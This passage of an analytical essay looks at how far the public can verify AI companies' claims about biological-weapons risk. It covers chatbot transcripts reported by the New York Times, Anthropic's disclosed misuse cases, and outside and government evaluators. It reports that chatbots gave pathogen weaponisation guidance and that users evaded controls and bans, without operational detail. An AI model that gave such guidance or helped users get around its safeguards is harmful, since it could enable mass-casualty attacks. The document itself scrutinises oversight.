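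Real tests raise false alarms, so readers need some detail about findings of danger too. But a false alarm mostly inconveniences legitimate users, while a company that wrongly claims its model lacks a dangerous ability may release it with weak safeguards, perhaps with open weights. The Frontier Model Forum's experts also noted that reporting a test that found no dangerous ability usually reveals less hazardous information. Reed and colleagues consider it especially important for a company to say what evidence would have led it to assign a higher level of risk. If no plausible score would have done so, the test didn't support the company's claim.

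This greater openness has a drawback, because the company may want to reuse the questions on its next model, which might pass. It should therefore publish its method and one redacted example but keep the other questions private. The argument also makes exaggeration harder to catch, because a company that reports a danger can withhold more of its evidence. An independent reviewer should examine the withheld evidence privately, particularly if the company is using it to argue for new laws.

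The argument also applies to fewer models than it once did. Anthropic now treats its leading models as able to give beginners significant help, and relies on safeguards to keep them safe. A company that claims its safeguards work can't publish its evidence as freely, because a full account of the tests would show attackers where the safeguards failed.

### Chatbot transcripts in the New York Times

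In April 2026 the New York Times reported on more than a dozen chatbot conversations supplied by biosecurity experts, some of whom had tested products for AI companies. According to the news site SFist, the experts said several widely available chatbots had given detailed answers about how to obtain pathogens, modify them and use them as weapons.

La Nación's *Bots de IA le explicaron a científicos cómo fabricar armas biológicas*, a Spanish version of the article, reports that David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, asked the newspaper not to print certain details of his conversation with a chatbot, including the name of the pathogen, because he feared inspiring an attack. He also declined to name the chatbot, which he had tested before its release, because he had signed a confidentiality agreement with the company. Unlike the omission of the pathogen's name, which protects the public,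 this omission mainly protects the company. Relman thought the safeguards the company added after his test were insufficient, but readers can't find out which product he meant.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. Diario Financiero's *Cómo ChatGPT, Claude y Gemini entregaron a científicos instrucciones para crear armas* also quotes Alexandra Sanderford, a safety lead at Anthropic, who distinguished plausible-sounding text from what a person would need to act.

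Each of the companies' claims needs its own check. Someone with the transcripts could search for each fact to see whether it was public, but this wouldn't show how much the chatbot had helped. Relman said his chatbot answered questions he hadn't thought to ask, and a search for known facts might not provide that help. Specialists would need the full text, and perhaps a laboratory test, to judge whether the answers contained enough detail to cause harm. The companies may be right, but their reply is as hard for an outsider to verify as the scientists' warning.

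The report is good evidence that chatbots, including some already on sale, would discuss such plans with experts. It can't show how often they did so, because the experts chose which conversations to share. It also doesn't show whether the advice was correct, or whether a beginner would have obtained it and done better with it than with internet search. The experts could have answered some of these questions safely by publishing how many conversations they held and how independent specialists graded the answers.

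### Anthropic's five biological cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report described misuse that the company had disrupted over about eight months, from fraud to cyberattacks. It included five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons development. Anthropic believed that no private company had published such evidence before.

The company disclosed the general kind of work each case involved, how it judged the risk, and that users had evaded its controls, including its ban on use from certain countries. It also admitted that in one case the operator was back within days after it banned the accounts, and that in another a model drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. These admissions make its disclosure more credible, because a company interested only in advertising its safeguards would probably have left them out.

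Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries. It said that they were working scientists, that it did not claim they intended harm, and that naming them could endanger them. It also said it was withholding the specific biological agents and techniques, but its case descriptions name some of the agents.

*Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) points to further gaps. In one case, when Claude refused requests, the users' software sent them to another company's model, but Anthropic didn't say which model or whether it answered. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it called "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 biological research efforts. It described most as ordinary civilian science and an unspecified number as having notable potential for other uses.

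Experts drew very different conclusions from the cases. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who read the report before publication, calling the cases chilling examples of state-sponsored weapons developers using leading AI models. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody could determine from the report whether the research had any connection to a state weapons programme.

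Koblentz reasoned that the pathogens under study already cause disease in parts of the world, so scientists have ordinary reasons to work on them, and that a military institute may be doing defensive research, as American ones do. Scientists who evade a company's controls may want to keep their work secret, which can be a sign of a weapons programme, or they may just want the best tools for their careers. To tell weapons work from legitimate research, he would look at each researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations and funding, and other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme.

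Koblentz's caution fits the published evidence better than Weber's conclusion. Anthropic withheld the names an outsider would need to make his checks, and it said it couldn't determine the scientists' purpose. Weber may have drawn on other knowledge of state programmes, but Volz says only that Weber reviewed the report, not that he saw the conversations or the names. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities where appropriate, and they may be able to investigate further.

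Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic for both catching the attempts and publishing them. He criticized the fact that it had done so voluntarily, noting that no US government policy requires developers to have their models evaluated for biological risks to national security. Other developers may have seen similar activity without reporting it, so a lack of published cases from another company doesn't show that its models are safer.

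### Evaluators who work outside the company

An outside evaluator can read what the public can't, but its opinion is useful only if the company being assessed can't control what the evaluator publishes. SecureBio has published rules for its own assessments. It accepts money from some companies to cover costs, discloses this, and refuses any payment that depends on the result. Companies see its reports in advance and may ask it to remove confidential business information, but they may not remove unfavourable findings. When SecureBio redacts something, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions. Readers can't verify that statement, but SecureBio has seen the missing material and doesn't sell the model.

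The evaluator's access also determines what a reader can conclude. SecureBio had eight days in April 2026 to test two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release. OpenAI switched off the external filters on biological content, but the model itself still refused many requests, so SecureBio could draw few conclusions from some of its tests. Three specialists also spent about 22 hours talking with the model. They did not systematically try to bypass its safeguards, and SecureBio said it was uncertain whether a highly motivated user could. An outsider can therefore rely on SecureBio's report as a check of the model's scores and ordinary behaviour, but not as evidence that its safeguards would withstand a determined attack.

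*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that SecureBio's specialists could examine a version without safeguards for a later model. This makes ability easier to measure accurately, because refusals can no longer hide what the model can do. The evaluator still needs the developer's goodwill to get the next model early, which gives it some reason to avoid conflict. A reader can look for signs of independence, such as whether the evaluator has ever published a finding that the developer disliked.

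### What governments test and what the law lets companies redact

Government testers don't depend on the company for money or need its permission to test an open-weight model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and printed the developer's claims beside its own results. Z.ai had called GLM-5.2 the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks, and CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding. CAISI judged its overall ability to be similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and behind that of the leading American models. The comparison didn't cover biology, but the same layout would let readers see where a company's safety claims differ from a government's results. But a government may have its own interest in the answer, especially when it tests a rival country's model.

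The law can require companies to publish some safety information even when the results are unwelcome. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Large developers must summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, give the results, and say whether outside evaluators took part. The law firm ZwillGen explains that developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

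These grounds are broad, and one of them, protecting trade secrets, has nothing to do with preventing an attack. But *California SB 53* (2025) also requires a developer to describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as the concern behind it allows, and to keep the unredacted text for five years. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A reader who finds a gap in a Californian report can learn what kind of reason the company gave, and the original should still exist if investigators ask for it. But the reader can't assume that any official has compared the two versions. The legislature also accepted in the law's findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that this may require further laws.

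Companies may sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers only the few providers whose models the Act treats as posing systemic risk. These providers give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model, but they publish only a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. They may leave out of the summary anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

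The code's separate transparency chapter follows a similar pattern. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies must keep technical documentation for at least 10 years and give it to the AI Office on request, but are only encouraged to publish it. The regulator can therefore examine much more than the public can. If the AI Office raises no objection to a model, outsiders know that officials were entitled to see the evidence, but not whether they examined it closely or found it convincing.
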